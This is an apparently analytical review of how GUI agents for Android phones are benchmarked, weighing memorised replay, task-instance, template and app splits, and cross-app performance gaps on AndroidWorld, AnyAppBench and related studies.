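AndroidWorld varies more than OSWorld or MobileWorld but less than DigiWorld. Its random seed fills the blanks in a task template and also affects what is on the phone at the start. For a task that deletes a file, the set-up program creates the file along with others that the agent should leave alone, which Rawles and colleagues call "noise". Replaying recorded taps might therefore delete the wrong file. The phone, the date and the version of every app stay fixed, and the benchmark does not systematically vary the visual theme, so D'Oro and colleagues count it as varying along only one axis.

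New values can make a template much easier or harder. In the expense tracker, the seed determines which category the agent must choose. "Housing" is visible straight away, but "Food" appears only after a sideways scroll, which Rawles and colleagues' agent consistently failed to discover. In one Markor template, the seed determines whether the agent must add text at the top of a note, add it at the bottom or replace the existing text. Replacing takes more steps because the agent has to select and delete the old text first.

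To measure the effect, Rawles and colleagues ran their best agent 20 times on each of five tasks with a constant seed, and another 20 times with changing seeds. With the constant seed, it never added the expense or edited the note. With changing seeds, it sometimes succeeded at each of these tasks, and the differences were statistically significant. Changing the phone and Android version mattered less. On a Pixel 5 with Android 12, the agent completed 28.4% of the benchmark's tasks, which is within the range of its scores on different seeds.

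Gu and colleagues found that 38 of the 116 templates give the same instance whatever the seed. In three of the 20 apps, no template varies. The templates "Take one photo" and "Pause the stopwatch" have no blanks to fill. But a template without blanks can still require different taps. One tells the agent to delete duplicate expenses, and the right taps depend on which expenses are in the app.

D'Oro and colleagues did not run their script on AndroidWorld. If replay worked on all 38 of these templates and on no others, it would score 33%, slightly more than the best agent in the original paper. This is a rough estimate, because replay might fail on some of the 38, for instance if a screen loaded more slowly than usual, and might succeed on a few other templates whose values don't affect the taps.

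For the other 78 templates, randomisation prevents replay only if the training and test seeds differ. By default, AndroidWorld runs one instance of each template with seed 30, which Rawles and colleagues used for their main results. An agent trained and tested with that seed would meet the same instances again. Gu and colleagues avoided this by reserving seed 30 and two others for testing. An AndroidWorld score is therefore easier to interpret if the agent's developers publish both their training and test seeds.

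### Memorised taps and memorised apps

The replay experiment shows what memorisation could achieve on a static test, but it doesn't show that trained agents rely on it. Claude's 45.7% on DigiWorld cannot come from blind repetition, which scored 6.9% there. The drop from its 70.6% on OSWorld doesn't measure memorisation, because the two benchmarks have different tasks and only OSWorld runs on a desktop. Gu and colleagues also found that agents trained with reinforcement learning improve on task instances absent from their training, an improvement that a fixed list of taps and typed words could not produce.

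A more direct test would be to run an agent on the same tasks from the original starting states and from altered ones, both before and after training. Most of the gain from training would disappear in the altered states if the agent had mainly learned sequences of taps, but would remain if it had learned to read the screen better. Each task would need many attempts, given how much chance affected the DigiWorld comparisons.

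DigiWorld's defence is also specific to blind replay. *EchoPath* (2026) describes a memory for GUI agents that stores a successful procedure and reuses it. It looks for each stored target in the current screenshot by matching images, and hands over to an agent if it finds no match. This sensibly saves a model from locating the same button every time a task recurs. Such a system could cope with a button that has moved, although a new theme might break the image matching. So a benchmark that stops a blind script may still reward a more flexible kind of memory.

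A larger limitation is that none of DigiWorld's four kinds of change alters an app's menus or workflows. Sending $50 on a white background involves the same series of screens as sending $200 on a black one. If a developer trained an agent on two million of the configurations and tested it on the rest, every app in the test would still have appeared in training.

Park and colleagues trained an agent with rewards for reaching intermediate goals on screens whose content differs between users, and its success rate for users absent from training rose from 55.1% to 64.5%. That gain is useful if people with different data will use the agent in the same apps. But only the content was new, so the result also does not show how much of the 9.4-point gain would carry over to an app with different menus.

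Machado and colleagues addressed the corresponding problems in Atari games separately. They used sticky actions to deal with memorised sequences. They also recommended tuning a method on one set of games and testing it on another, to see whether it worked beyond the games used for tuning. Gu and colleagues' app split is the equivalent of this game split for GUI agents.

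## Gains on new task instances, new task templates and new apps

In March 2026, Gu and colleagues released their app split and two less strict splits as a benchmark called AndroidWorld-Generalization. They trained the same model on each split and compared the gains. The comparison is direct evidence of how much of a gain carries over to apps the agent did not train in, although the test sets are small.

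### The three splits

| What is new in the test | Training set | Test set | Apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instances | 1,149 instances of 78 templates | 234 instances of the same 78 templates | The same 17 in both |
| Task templates | 836 instances of 57 templates | 54 instances of 18 other templates | The same 14 in both |
| Apps | 905 instances of 62 templates | 48 instances of 16 other templates | 12 in training, 5 others in the test |

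All three splits use only templates that change with the random seed, and each test template appears with three seeds not used in training. For the template split, Gu and colleagues dropped three apps that had only one such template and divided the templates of every other app roughly three to one. If a medium or hard template was used for testing, at least one template of equal or lower difficulty from the same app stayed in training.

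The training and test sets were also balanced for difficulty. AndroidWorld rates each template from 1 (easy) to 3 (hard), and each of the six sets averages between 1.68 and 1.72.

The five test apps are a sound recorder, a clock, the map app OsmAnd, the to-do list Tasks and the recipe app Broccoli. Gu and colleagues illustrate the split with a camera app, which isn't among the five. Broccoli supplies half of the templates in the test for new apps (eight of 16).

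### How the agent trained

The starting model, UI-TARS-7B-SFT, is a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model that its developers had already fine-tuned to operate screens. According to *UI-TARS* (2025), the training data totaled about 50 billion tokens and included some 145,000 recorded action sequences on phones, taken from public datasets such as AndroidControl. The model had therefore encountered many apps before Gu and colleagues began their work.

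The agent receives its full history of screenshots, thoughts and actions, and writes a short thought before each new action. Gu and colleagues added an "answer" action, because some AndroidWorld tasks require the agent to answer a question, and limited every attempt to 20 steps.

Training used Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares several attempts at the same task. At each training step, the agent made eight attempts at each of two sampled task instances. The reward came only from AndroidWorld's checker, with no bonus for partial progress. Training also penalized the model for drifting far from its starting version.

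A run of 500 steps involves 1,000 draws and 8,000 attempts. The app split has 905 training instances, so each instance is drawn about once on average and each template about 16 times. The agent therefore has little opportunity to memorise particular instances, but much more to learn the templates and the apps.

### Gains after 500 steps

| Training method | New instances | New templates | New apps |
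|---|---|---|---|
| Group Relative Policy Optimization | 21.8 points | 15.7 points | 8.3 points |
| Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) | 17.1 points | 15.7 points | 8.3 points |

PPO is an older reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates how much each piece of the model's output contributed to the final reward, rather than comparing attempts at the same task. Gu and colleagues ran it to show that their training system works with more than one algorithm, but the results also help check whether the pattern of gains depends on the algorithm. With PPO, the agent gained almost as much on new templates as on new instances, so the difference between those two does depend on the algorithm. The gain in new apps was smaller with both algorithms.

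If the test sets were comparable, the inflation would be 21.8 − 8.3 = 13.5 points with the first method and 8.8 points with PPO, so between half and three fifths of the gain in familiar apps would not appear in new ones.

The paper's abstract gives a different figure for new instances, 26.1 points, alongside the 15.7 and 8.3. It comes from a 2,000-step run that started with easy tasks, added medium and hard ones later, and raised the success rate from 23.0% to 49.1%. To allow comparison with published scores, Gu and colleagues tested this agent on all 116 AndroidWorld templates, including 38 that never occurred in its training. The 26.1 points therefore reflect longer training and a different test, in which about a third of the templates were themselves new. *CoAdapt-GUI* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the contrast between 26.1 and 8.3, but the like-for-like contrast is between 21.8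 and 8.3.

Gu and colleagues saved copies of the model during training and tested them only after it had finished, so the test results could not influence training. On new instances, test success rose substantially over the 500 steps. On new templates and in new apps, it levelled off early while training success kept rising. More training of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap.

Memorised instances probably do not explain why the training curve kept rising. If the curve records the attempts made during training, as is usual, most of those attempts were at instances the agent had not seen before. The agent must then have kept learning something specific to the templates or the apps.

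Gu and colleagues took five new templates on which the agent failed before training and succeeded afterwards, and matched each with a training template that could have taught the necessary skill. In four of the five pairs, both templates belong to the same app, and some are very similar. In one pair, for example, the agent must create a favourite location marker at given coordinates for one template and a location marker at given coordinates for the other. In the fifth pair, practice in filling in a contact form may have helped with an expense form. Gu and colleagues matched the templates after seeing the results, so the pairs illustrate how skills might have transferred but don't prove that they did. The pairs do show that when a benchmark is split by template, the training and test tasks can still use many of the same app functions.

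### Four tasks out of 48

A gain of 8.3 points on 48 instances means the agent completed four more tasks. Guo and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Gu's, report that the trained agent completed 13 tasks (27.1%) in the five new apps, so it must have completed about nine before training.

Such a change could easily be luck. If training made no difference, and any task whose outcome changed was equally likely to improve or worsen, four changes would all be improvements one time in 16. The net gain of four could also consist of seven tasks gained and three lost, which would be weaker evidence. PPO's identical gain of 8.3 points is some reassurance, but that run used the same starting model and the same 48 tasks.

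The ordering is uncertain for the same reason. If the outcomes were independent, the standard error would be about 4 points for the gain on new instances and between 8 and 9 points for the gain in new apps. The difference of 13.5 points would then have a 95% interval of roughly −5 to 32. The difference between new templates and new apps, 7.4 points, is smaller still and says almost nothing on its own. (Even the 15.7 is slightly odd, because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 54. It would fit eight out of 51, as if one template were missing from the test.)

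The three test sets also contain different tasks. Two sets with the same average difficulty rating may still differ in how hard an agent finds them or how easily it improves on them, and here one recipe app could account for much of the result. Tran and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the app, which lowers success by about 13 points on average.

A quarter of the test for new apps consists of questions about the to-do list, such as which tasks are due on a certain date. The starting model got no questions right in AndroidWorld, probably because it had no practice with the added "answer" action. An agent could learn that action from questions about a calendar and then use it in the to-do list. That would be real but very narrow transfer. Four more correct answers would account for the whole gain. Gu and colleagues give no breakdown by app that would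 show whether this happened.

The five apps may not be new to the model either. They were absent from the reinforcement learning, but Gu and colleagues don't report checking whether they appear in the data used to build UI-TARS. If some of them do, the split compares apps the model practised on heavily and recently with apps it practised on less and earlier, and the gap for a completely unfamiliar app might be larger. The test also isn't fully separate from the reinforcement learning, because one of the 16 templates Guo and colleagues list involves copying recipes from Markor, which was a training app.

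All three gains may also overstate how much better the agent became at using phones. *UI-TARS* reports 33.0% on AndroidWorld for the same model that scored 23.0% when Gu and colleagues ran it. The new prompt and the 20-step limit may explain part of the difference. Scores within one set-up can still be compared, but the agent may have partly learned how to work within that set-up, which would help it in both old and new apps.

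Despite these problems, the results are consistent, and they give good reason to believe that a gain measured in the training apps overstates the gain in other apps. Two algorithms produced a smaller gain in new apps than on new instances, and test success in new apps stalled while training success rose. The results are a poor basis for estimating how large the overstatement is. The claim that 38% of the gain transfers, computed by dividing 8.3 by 21.8, is far more precise than the data allow.

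### A memory built in other apps

A low gain in new apps might be due to a weakness in the training method rather than a general limit. *UI-Mem* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve transfer by giving the agent a written memory during reinforcement learning.

The memory has three kinds of entry. Workflows list the stages of a task, such as opening the mail app, choosing a recipient, typing the message and sending it. Subtask skills describe how to carry out one stage. Failure patterns record mistakes, such as tapping "save" before entering a file name. A language model replaces specific names and values with blanks, so an entry written for one task can apply to another.

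An agent that always had such notes might learn to follow them instead of learning the task. Xiao and colleagues therefore have the agent attempt each task four times, sometimes with all three kinds of entry, sometimes with only the workflow and sometimes with no help. Success without help earns a bonus, and the help decreases as the agent improves. After each round, a language model extracts new entries from the successes and failures.

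Training Qwen3-VL-8B on 256 task instructions raised its success rate on AndroidWorld from 47.6% to 66.8%, or to 71.1% if the agent could also consult its memory during the test. Ordinary training without the memory reached 53.0%. On AndroidLab, the success rate rose from 34.8% to 43.5%, or to 44.9% with the memory.

Xiao and colleagues describe both benchmarks as tests on tasks outside the training domain, but the apps probably aren't outside it. One of their example memory entries is a template for renaming a file in Markor, an AndroidWorld app, and another comes from the sound recorder. Some of the training instructions were adapted from AndroidLab. The 19.2-point gain on AndroidWorld therefore can't count as a gain on new apps.

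The better evidence comes from five AndroidLab apps that were absent from training: Bluecoins (personal finance), Cantook (e-books), Maps.me, Pi Music and Zoom. Without the memory, the trained agent matched or beat the starting model in each app. Consulting the memory helped further, most of all in Bluecoins and Maps.me. This suggests that lessons from some apps can help in others, and abstract notes seem a sensible way to carry them over. But AndroidLab is small, so a difference in any single app depends on a handful of tasks. There is also no comparable test of the ordinary training method in these apps, so it is unclear how much of the transfer is due to the memory.

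### Practising in the test apps

Another response to poor results in new apps is to train the agent in them. Gu and colleagues took the agent that had trained for 500 steps in the 12 training apps and gave it eight extra task instances in each of the five test apps. These came from the same 16 templates as the test instances but used different seeds. After 50 more training steps, they tested the agent on the usual 48 instances.

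When Gu and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each app, the agent went from 13 completed tasks to 18, a gain of 10.4 points. When they trained one model on all five apps together, the gain was only about 4 points, or two tasks. They credit the 6.3-point difference, which is only three tasks, to personalisation. Another explanation is that each separate model used all 50 steps on one app, while the shared model had to divide them among five.

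Training on only eight instances per app can still involve many attempts. If each step involved 16 attempts, as in the main training, 50 steps would amount to 800 attempts in one app, and the checker would evaluate each one.

This practice creates the overlap that the app split was designed to remove. It is legitimate because Gu and colleagues describe it, report the score before it, and test on instances the agent has not seen. The final 37.5% shows how well the agent performs after practising these kinds of task in these apps, so it is the right figure for someone who intends to give an agent such practice.

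If a developer published the 37.5% score without mentioning the practice, readers would take it as performance in unfamiliar apps, where the agent scored 27.1%. They might also conclude that this agent has better general skills than one that scored 30% without practice. The same training would count as contamination if the developer didn't disclose it.

*MobileForge* (2026) presents a system that adapts mobile agents without human labels by generating tasks and judging attempts in the target apps themselves. The paper discloses among its limitations that training covers only apps on the AndroidWorld side, so readers can treat its AndroidWorld score as a result after practice in the benchmark's apps.

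Even if the practice is declared, using Gu and colleagues' method on a real phone would require a checker that recognises success, a way to reset the app and permission to fail hundreds of times. The checker is hard to replace. In a separate experiment on easy tasks, they trained one agent with AndroidWorld's checker and another with verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 400 steps, the agent trained with the checker had gained 26.2 points and the other 11.5. Gemini accepted too many failed attempts, so the success rate based on its verdicts was 10 points above the checker's early in training and 20 points above it later.

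*One Rollout Is All You Get* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies what an agent can learn without these aids. The agent attempts each task once, in the order the tasks arrive, and never sees the benchmark's score. A second model judges whether each attempt succeeded. The successful attempts, and the completed parts of failed ones, are then used to update a small set of added weights.

On a stream of 40 MobileWorld tasks that each appeared three times, this raised the success rate of UI-TARS-7B from 6.1% to 9.2% and that of Qwen3-VL-8B from 9.7% to 13.3%. Gains on two web benchmarks were three to six points. These gains are smaller than the 10.4 points from practice with a checker, though the tasks differ too much for a close comparison. They also include improvement on tasks the agent had already attempted, since every task recurred.

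### Notes and new weights together

In CoAdapt-GUI, the agent also practises in the test apps with a checker, but the practice changes both the model's weights and a set of written notes. The notes cover when a procedure applies, its stages, what can go wrong and how to confirm success. The agent starts with notes from its training apps. An automatic filter rejects any that mention app names, button labels or screen positions, so that the agent doesn't look for one app's buttons in another.

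During practice, the agent attempts the same tasks with competing versions of the notes, and each version gains or loses rating points based on the results. Claude Opus 4.7 compares successful and failed attempts and proposes revisions to the notes. The method also updates the model's weights by comparing attempts, but only attempts at the same task with the same notes, because otherwise it might credit the model for a success that was due to better notes. Both the notes and the weights are frozen for the test.

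Guo and colleagues tested this on the same 48 instances in five new apps, starting from the agent that Gu and colleagues had trained. With notes from the training apps and no practice, the agent completed 28.8% of the tasks. The rate rose to 35.0% with practice that revised only the notes, and to 45.0% with practice that changed both the notes and the weights. They quote Gu and colleagues' results of 27.1% without practice and 37.5% with practice that changed only the weights.

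The 45.0% is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so the randomness of a single run probably doesn't explain the lead over 37.5%. But the lead is less than four tasks, and Guo and colleagues did not rerun the experiments behind the two earlier results in their own set-up. Their agent also had help from Claude, a much stronger model, so some of the improvement may come from information from Claude about recipe apps and to-do lists, which the agent could read in its notes.

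In this experiment, as in Gu and colleagues', practice and test share all 16 templates, so we can't tell from either result whether the agent learned to use the app or only to do the tasks in the test. Guo and colleagues built a second benchmark, AndroidWorld Plus, to distinguish the two. It adds six apps from other benchmarks to AndroidWorld and has 191 templates in 25 apps, 12 for training and 13 for testing. Within the test apps, the agent practises on 60 templates and is tested on 35 others. In Broccoli, for example, it practises adding recipes and removing duplicates, and the test asks it to delete particular recipes.

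The agent is Qwen3-VL-8B after some training in the 12 training apps. The results cover 105 test attempts, grouped by whether the test app shares a Google Play category with any training app.

| What the agent had | Apps in a familiar category | Apps in a new category | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes, no practice | 47.2% | 29.4% | 38.6% |
| Notes from the training apps | 56.5% | 29.4% | 43.3% |
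| Practice that changed the weights | 53.7% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| Practice that changed the notes | 63.9% | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| Practice that changed both | 70.4% | 34.3% | 52.9% |

Changing only the weights added 1.4 points, compared with 10.4 in Gu and colleagues' experiment. The models, apps and training settings differ, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, one would expect this difference if most of the 10.4 points came from practising templates that were also in the test. The difference also weakens Gu and colleagues' adaptation result as evidence that knowing an app helps by itself. The written notes did better on new templates, perhaps because advice such as "check that the item has gone from the list" applies to many tasks.

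The full method gained 23.2 points in apps from familiar categories and 4.9 points in other apps, where the gain amounts to two or three of 51 attempts. Part of this difference comes from the design, since the agent received notes from training apps only if the category matched. Those notes account for 9.3 of the 23.2 points. Practice added the other 13.9, which is still well above the 4.9 points in other apps.

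Practice in a new app thus seems to help more when the agent has already trained on apps of roughly the same kind. However, the categories are broad, with "productivity" covering both a calendar and note-taking apps. The apps in the other group, which handle maps, recipes and fitness records, may also be harder, as the lower starting score suggests.

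## The same task in a different app

Gu and colleagues measured their 8.3-point gain on new tasks in new apps. AnyAppBench, which Tran and colleagues released in September 2026, changes only the app.

The benchmark covers ten categories of app: to-do lists, notes, finance, music, calendars, text messages, file managers, maps, contacts and clocks. Each category has ten task templates. Of these 100 templates, 48 keep the intent of an AndroidWorld task and 52 are new, such as forwarding a message thread or adding a world clock. Each template runs in AndroidWorld's app for that category (two apps for notes) and in two to five others. In total, there are 11 original apps, 41 new ones and 520 pairs of task and app.

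Each template has the same step limit in every app, so an agent gets no extra steps in an app with longer menus. Because apps store their data differently, Tran and colleagues wrote a checker for each pair. Each checker reads the app's stored data, the final screen or both.

They gave 13 agents three attempts at each pair. Five are models trained to operate screens, three are general open models, and two are closed models, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Two more are hybrids in which one of these closed models plans and a separate model finds the right place on the screen. The last agent, Mobile-Agent-v3, adds planning, memory and reflection to a base model.

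### Setting an alarm in two apps

An early experiment shows that a task learned in one app may not carry over to another. In *AppBuddy*, Shvo, Hu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to set an alarm in an open-source clock app, which takes at least three actions. The agent received a numbered list of buttons and fields with their text descriptions, rather than an image of the screen, and chose a number. It learned the task but failed to set an alarm in Android's own clock app, which is similar.

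Shvo and colleagues suspected that the agent had memorised the numbers, so they shuffled the list during training. It still failed in the second app, Android's clock. Both apps have a plus button for adding an alarm, but only the button in Android's clock has a hidden description, "add alarm", so the agent could not have learned to look for one in training. After they added similar descriptions to the training app and kept shuffling the list, the agent could set an alarm in both apps.

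In the training app, the agent with the unshuffled list reached a high success rate sooner, so a benchmark confined to that app would have made it look like the better learner.

Current agents usually see a screenshot, so a missing description matters less, but they can still fail in a different clock app. AnyAppBench has seven new clock templates, four of them about alarms. On these seven, the 13 agents averaged 86.8% in Google Clock and 17.6% in an app called Clock You. On the three inherited templates, which involve the timer and stopwatch, they averaged 74.4% in Google Clock and 62.4% in Clock You.

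The low scores in Clock You probably come from some feature of the app that obstructs nearly every agent, rather than from differences in training. No agent exceeded 28.6% on the seven templates there, and Gemini-3.1-Pro, which never failed them in Google Clock, scored 23.8%. The checkers may also contribute, since they read alarms from stored data in two of the clock apps and from the screen in the others.

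### The cross-app gap

To calculate the cross-app gap, Tran and colleagues first find the success rate in each app, averaged over its templates and runs. Then

cross-app gap = average over the new apps − average over the original apps

Contacts are an extreme example. The 13 agents averaged about 70% success in Google Contacts and 49%, 33%, 27% and 14% in the four new apps. The average across the new apps is 31%, which is 39 points lower than in Google Contacts.

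Across all ten kinds of app, the 11 non-hybrid agents completed 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones, a gap of 11.4 points. With the hybrids included, the figures are 43.6% and 31.4%. On the 50 templates for messages, files, maps, contacts and clocks, agents succeeded more often in the original app on 39, less often on 10 and equally often on one.

Every app has equal weight, so a kind with five new apps counts for more in the second average than a kind with two. This matters little, because averaging the ten separate gaps gives nearly the same result. The small number of original apps is a bigger problem. Tran and colleagues treat Google Clock as the original clock app in their results tables, but their list of apps has a different app, called Clock, as the original. Averaging their per-app results for all 13 agents gives a gap of about 15 points with Google Clock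 as the original and about 10 with Clock. Because one app out of 11 can make that much difference, the gap is best read as roughly 10 to 15 points.

All 13 agents did worse in the new apps, on both inherited and new templates. On the inherited templates, the drop ranged from 2.6 points for UI-Venus-7B, one of the screen-trained models, to 29.0 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. Stronger agents tended to drop more, partly because weak agents started with low scores. UI-Venus-7B completed only 25.1% of these tasks in the original apps. Gemini-3.1-Pro fell from 81.1% to 52.1%, which is still higher than most of the other agents scored in the original apps.

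The gap also varies with the kind of app. In the per-app results, it is about 30 points for clocks, 12 to 15 for to-do lists, notes, finance, music and calendars, 8 for messages, and only 3 for file managers. For maps, scores are slightly higher in the new apps.

The calendar results depend heavily on which new app is used. The agents did slightly better in Fossify Calendar, a fork of the original app, than in the original, Simple Calendar Pro (37% against 32%). In the other three new calendars, they averaged between 10% and 18%. Excluding the fork would considerably widen the gap between the original calendar and the new ones.

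### Advice that ignores the app

An agent may fail in a new app because it can't work out the steps of the task, or because it can't carry them out on an unfamiliar screen. To separate these explanations, Tran and colleagues used Gemini-3.1-Pro to turn each instruction into a short list of sub-goals. For setting an alarm, the sub-goals might be to open the alarm screen, choose the time and save. They gave Gemini only the instruction, so the list was the same for every app and didn't name any app's buttons.

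Five agents then attempted the tasks with and without the list, which gave 5,165 matched pairs of attempts. For messages, files, maps, contacts and clocks, the list raised the success rate from 37.8% to 40.9%. It helped more in the original apps (6.2 points) than in the new ones (2.3), so the gap in success rate between them widened from 14.9 to 18.8 points, although this could be due to chance. For the other five kinds of app, the list lowered the success rate from 18.3% to 14.8%. Overall, the agents gained 402 successes with the list and lost 431.

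Agents probably know roughly what to do in most cases but have trouble doing it in the new app. One of Tran and colleagues' examples fits this explanation. GPT-5.1 created a contact and marked it as a favourite in Google Contacts, but in Right Contact it entered the name and number without saving the contact or marking it as a favourite. However, the experiment tested particular lists of instructions, and some may have been unhelpful. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 10.7 points in the second group of apps, so extra instructions can evidently confuse an agent.

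Tran and colleagues also used two models to assign each failure to one of six causes. The models agreed in only 25.9% of cases, so the classifications are weak evidence about why agents fail.

### Why the gap doesn't prove contamination

We would expect a gap if the agents had trained in the original apps and not in the new ones, but also if the new apps were harder. A person can complete every task in every app, but that doesn't make the apps equally easy. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the apps may differ in terminology, permissions and the number of steps a task takes.

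The two largest gaps, for contacts and clocks, both involve an original app made by Google. Google's apps may be unusually easy to use. They are also so widespread that any large model's training data probably includes descriptions of them, even if its developer never trained it in AndroidWorld.

Some failures have little to do with app knowledge. In Chrono, one of the new clock apps, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.1 each failed all 30 attempts. When Gemini only planned and a separate model located the controls, the two together completed 28 of the 30. Gemini could evidently plan the tasks, so its earlier failures may have come from selecting the wrong point on the screen or from a technical fault.

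The main obstacle to explaining the gap is that the agents' training is mostly undisclosed. Tran and colleagues say that AnyAppBench doesn't strictly test generalisation to unseen apps, because the exposure of closed and screen-trained models is "generally unknown". Some agents may have trained in the new apps, and others may have trained in neither group of apps. Whatever its cause, the gap is good evidence that a score in one app doesn't predict success in another.

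### Inherited and new templates

Another comparison uses only the original apps, so it doesn't depend on whether the new apps are harder. It compares the 48 inherited templates with the 52 new ones. An agent fitted to AndroidWorld's tasks should do better on the inherited templates, while an agent that had only learned the apps might do well on both.

The table's first three columns of figures come from Tran and colleagues' main results. The last column gives the change, recalculated from their per-app results for messages, files, maps, contacts and clocks.

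| Agent | Inherited templates | New templates | Change in points | Change in five kinds of app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Voyager-4B | 53.9% | 23.2% | −30.7 | −28 |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 48.9% | 34.2% | −14.7 | −19 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 31.6% | 21.6% | −10.0 | −19 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 42.5% | 39.8% | −2.7 | −14 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.1% | 79.0% | −2.1 | −5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.7% | 21.4% | +0.7 | −9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.4% | 40.0% | +1.6 | −3 |
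| GPT-5.1 hybrid | 66.2% | 70.4% | +4.2 | +6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4% | 66.6% | +6.2 | −1 |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 33.7% | 41.4% | +7.7 | −2 |
| UI-Venus-7B | 25.1% | 32.8% | +7.7 | −9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro hybrid | 73.8% | 82.0% | +8.2 | +4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 21.7% | 35.2% | +13.5 | +13 |

The success rate of UI-Voyager-4B, a small agent from Tencent, falls by more than half on new templates. In the main results, success rates barely change for both Gemini-3.1-Pro, the strongest agent working alone, and Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the weakest.

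UI-Voyager's fall of 30.7 points has little effect on the average over all 13 agents, which is 46.0% on inherited templates and 45.2% on new ones. The fall lowers the second average by only 2.4 points, and eight agents did better on the new templates. Tran and colleagues use the averages to show that the cross-app gap doesn't depend on whether the templates are inherited (13.3 points) or new (13.8 points). That use is fair, but an average over agents with different training can't show whether one of them was fitted to AndroidWorld's templates.

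The main results also conflict with the paper's per-app tables. In those tables, UI-Voyager averages 58.0% on inherited templates and 30.3% on new ones across the 11 original apps, Gemini-3.1-Pro averages 86.3% and 65.1%, and Qwen3-VL-8B averages 27.5% and 18.7%. Every agent does worse on the new templates, and GPT-5.1's score falls almost as far as UI-Voyager's. The paper's two lists of templates differ on which notes, finance, music and calendar templates are inherited, which may partly explain the conflict.

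The last column is safer because it leaves those apps out. For the five kinds of app it covers, Tran and colleagues checked each template's details against the benchmark's code. UI-Voyager again has the largest drop, and Gemini-3.1-Pro has a small one. So the pattern probably isn't just an error in the main table, though the exact figures are unreliable.

About half of UI-Voyager's fall in the last column comes from Simple SMS Messenger. In that app, UI-Voyager succeeded on 94.4% of attempts at the inherited templates, such as sending a message or replying to one, but on only 25.0% at the four new templates, which involve drafts, deleting a conversation and forwarding a message. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 94.4% on the inherited templates and 91.7% on the new ones. UI-Voyager can send messages reliably in this app, but that ability seems to help it little with the app's other functions.

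One would expect this from an agent fitted to AndroidWorld's templates, but there are other possible causes. The new templates may be harder in ways that a large model can handle and a small one can't, and UI-Voyager is the smallest of the 13 agents. Chance matters too, since the five kinds of app have only 16 inherited templates in total. And UI-Voyager stands out because its fall is the largest, so luck probably exaggerated it somewhat.

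### What UI-Voyager trained on

In *UI-Voyager*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a general open model, on more than 7,000 tasks from AndroidWorld. A generator produced the tasks by changing details of the original templates, such as times, quantities and files. If it used all 116 templates equally, it made about 60 versions of each. Lin, Liu and colleagues say they follow MobileRL, for which Xu and colleagues used 2,000 tasks.

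Lin and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts, as AppVLM's developers had done. Three rounds of this raised its success rate on AndroidWorld from 37% to 73%. They then looked for screens where a successful and a failed attempt at the same task had led to different actions, and trained the model to take the action from the successful attempt. This raised the success rate to 81.0%, just above the human figure of 80%.

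Lin and colleagues generated new tasks for each round "to maintain novelty and prevent overfitting", but new values alone don't keep an agent from specialising in the templates. The paper mentions no template or app excluded from training. The agent's score of 81.0% is an average over 64 runs with random values, so it is a precise estimate of performance on familiar templates in familiar apps. Lin and colleagues tested the agent on no other benchmark.

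UI-Voyager completed 81.0% of tasks on AndroidWorld, but 53.9% of the AnyAppBench tasks that use AndroidWorld's templates and original apps. This drop doesn't measure contamination, because AnyAppBench uses fewer of AndroidWorld's tasks and a different set-up. UI-Voyager was trained with an action that opens an app by name and another that answers a question, and AnyAppBench's six basic actions include neither. Lin and colleagues warn that an agent trained with one set of actions may be less reliable with another.

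### UI-Voyager and an untrained relative

To see what training in AndroidWorld added, one would compare UI-Voyager with Qwen3-VL-4B, the model it started from. Tran and colleagues didn't test that model, but they tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a larger model from the same series. The table compares UI-Voyager with Qwen3-VL-8B using averages of the per-app results, with Google Clock as the original clock app.

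| Templates | Apps | UI-Voyager-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | UI-Voyager's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Original | 58.0% | 27.5% | 30.5 points |
| Inherited | New | 38.5% | 23.6% | 14.9 points |
| New | Original | 30.3% | 18.7% | 11.6 points |
| New | New | 10.9% | 14.3% | −3.4 points |

UI-Voyager's lead shrinks by about 15 points when the apps are new and by 18 or 19 when the templates are new. When both are new, it has no lead. UI-Voyager seems to have learned a good deal about AndroidWorld's apps and at least as much about its kinds of task, since a general improvement in using phones should have left some lead in the last row. On inherited templates, it keeps half of its lead in new apps, so part of what it learned about the tasks still helps there.

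The contacts tasks are the clearest case. UI-Voyager succeeded in all six attempts at the two inherited contacts templates in Google Contacts, but in none of its 24 attempts at the same templates in the four new apps. Qwen3-VL-8B never succeeded in Google Contacts but did in half of its attempts in two of the new apps. UI-Voyager's training may therefore have made it worse in some apps outside AndroidWorld, though the number of attempts is small.

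These estimates are rough. Qwen3-VL-8B is not UI-Voyager's starting model, and its own training data may have included some of these apps. Only the template comparison depends on the disputed labels, but if Clock is treated as the original clock app, the part of the lead that depends on familiar apps falls from 15 points to about 7. Both agents also do badly on new templates in new apps, which leaves less room for either to lead.

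### Comparing agents with known exposure

A better experiment would measure inflation directly by running the same agent on the same templates in the original and new apps, both before and after training. The cross-app gap uses only the scores after training, so it also includes any extra difficulty the new apps posed before training.

Several developers already have suitable pairs of models. Lin and colleagues could test Qwen3-VL-4B alongside the final UI-Voyager. Xu and colleagues could compare MobileRL's model from just before reinforcement learning, which scored 56.8% on AndroidWorld, with the one from after it, which scored 72.0%, though someone would have to check whether the earlier demonstrations used the same apps. The agent in *Succeed or Learn Slowly* (2025) has a better-documented history. It was fine-tuned on AndroidControl, which contains almost none of AndroidWorld's apps,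 and then trained by reinforcement learning in AndroidWorld. If the new apps are also absent from AndroidControl, the models from before and after the second stage would differ in their exposure to the original apps but not to the new ones.

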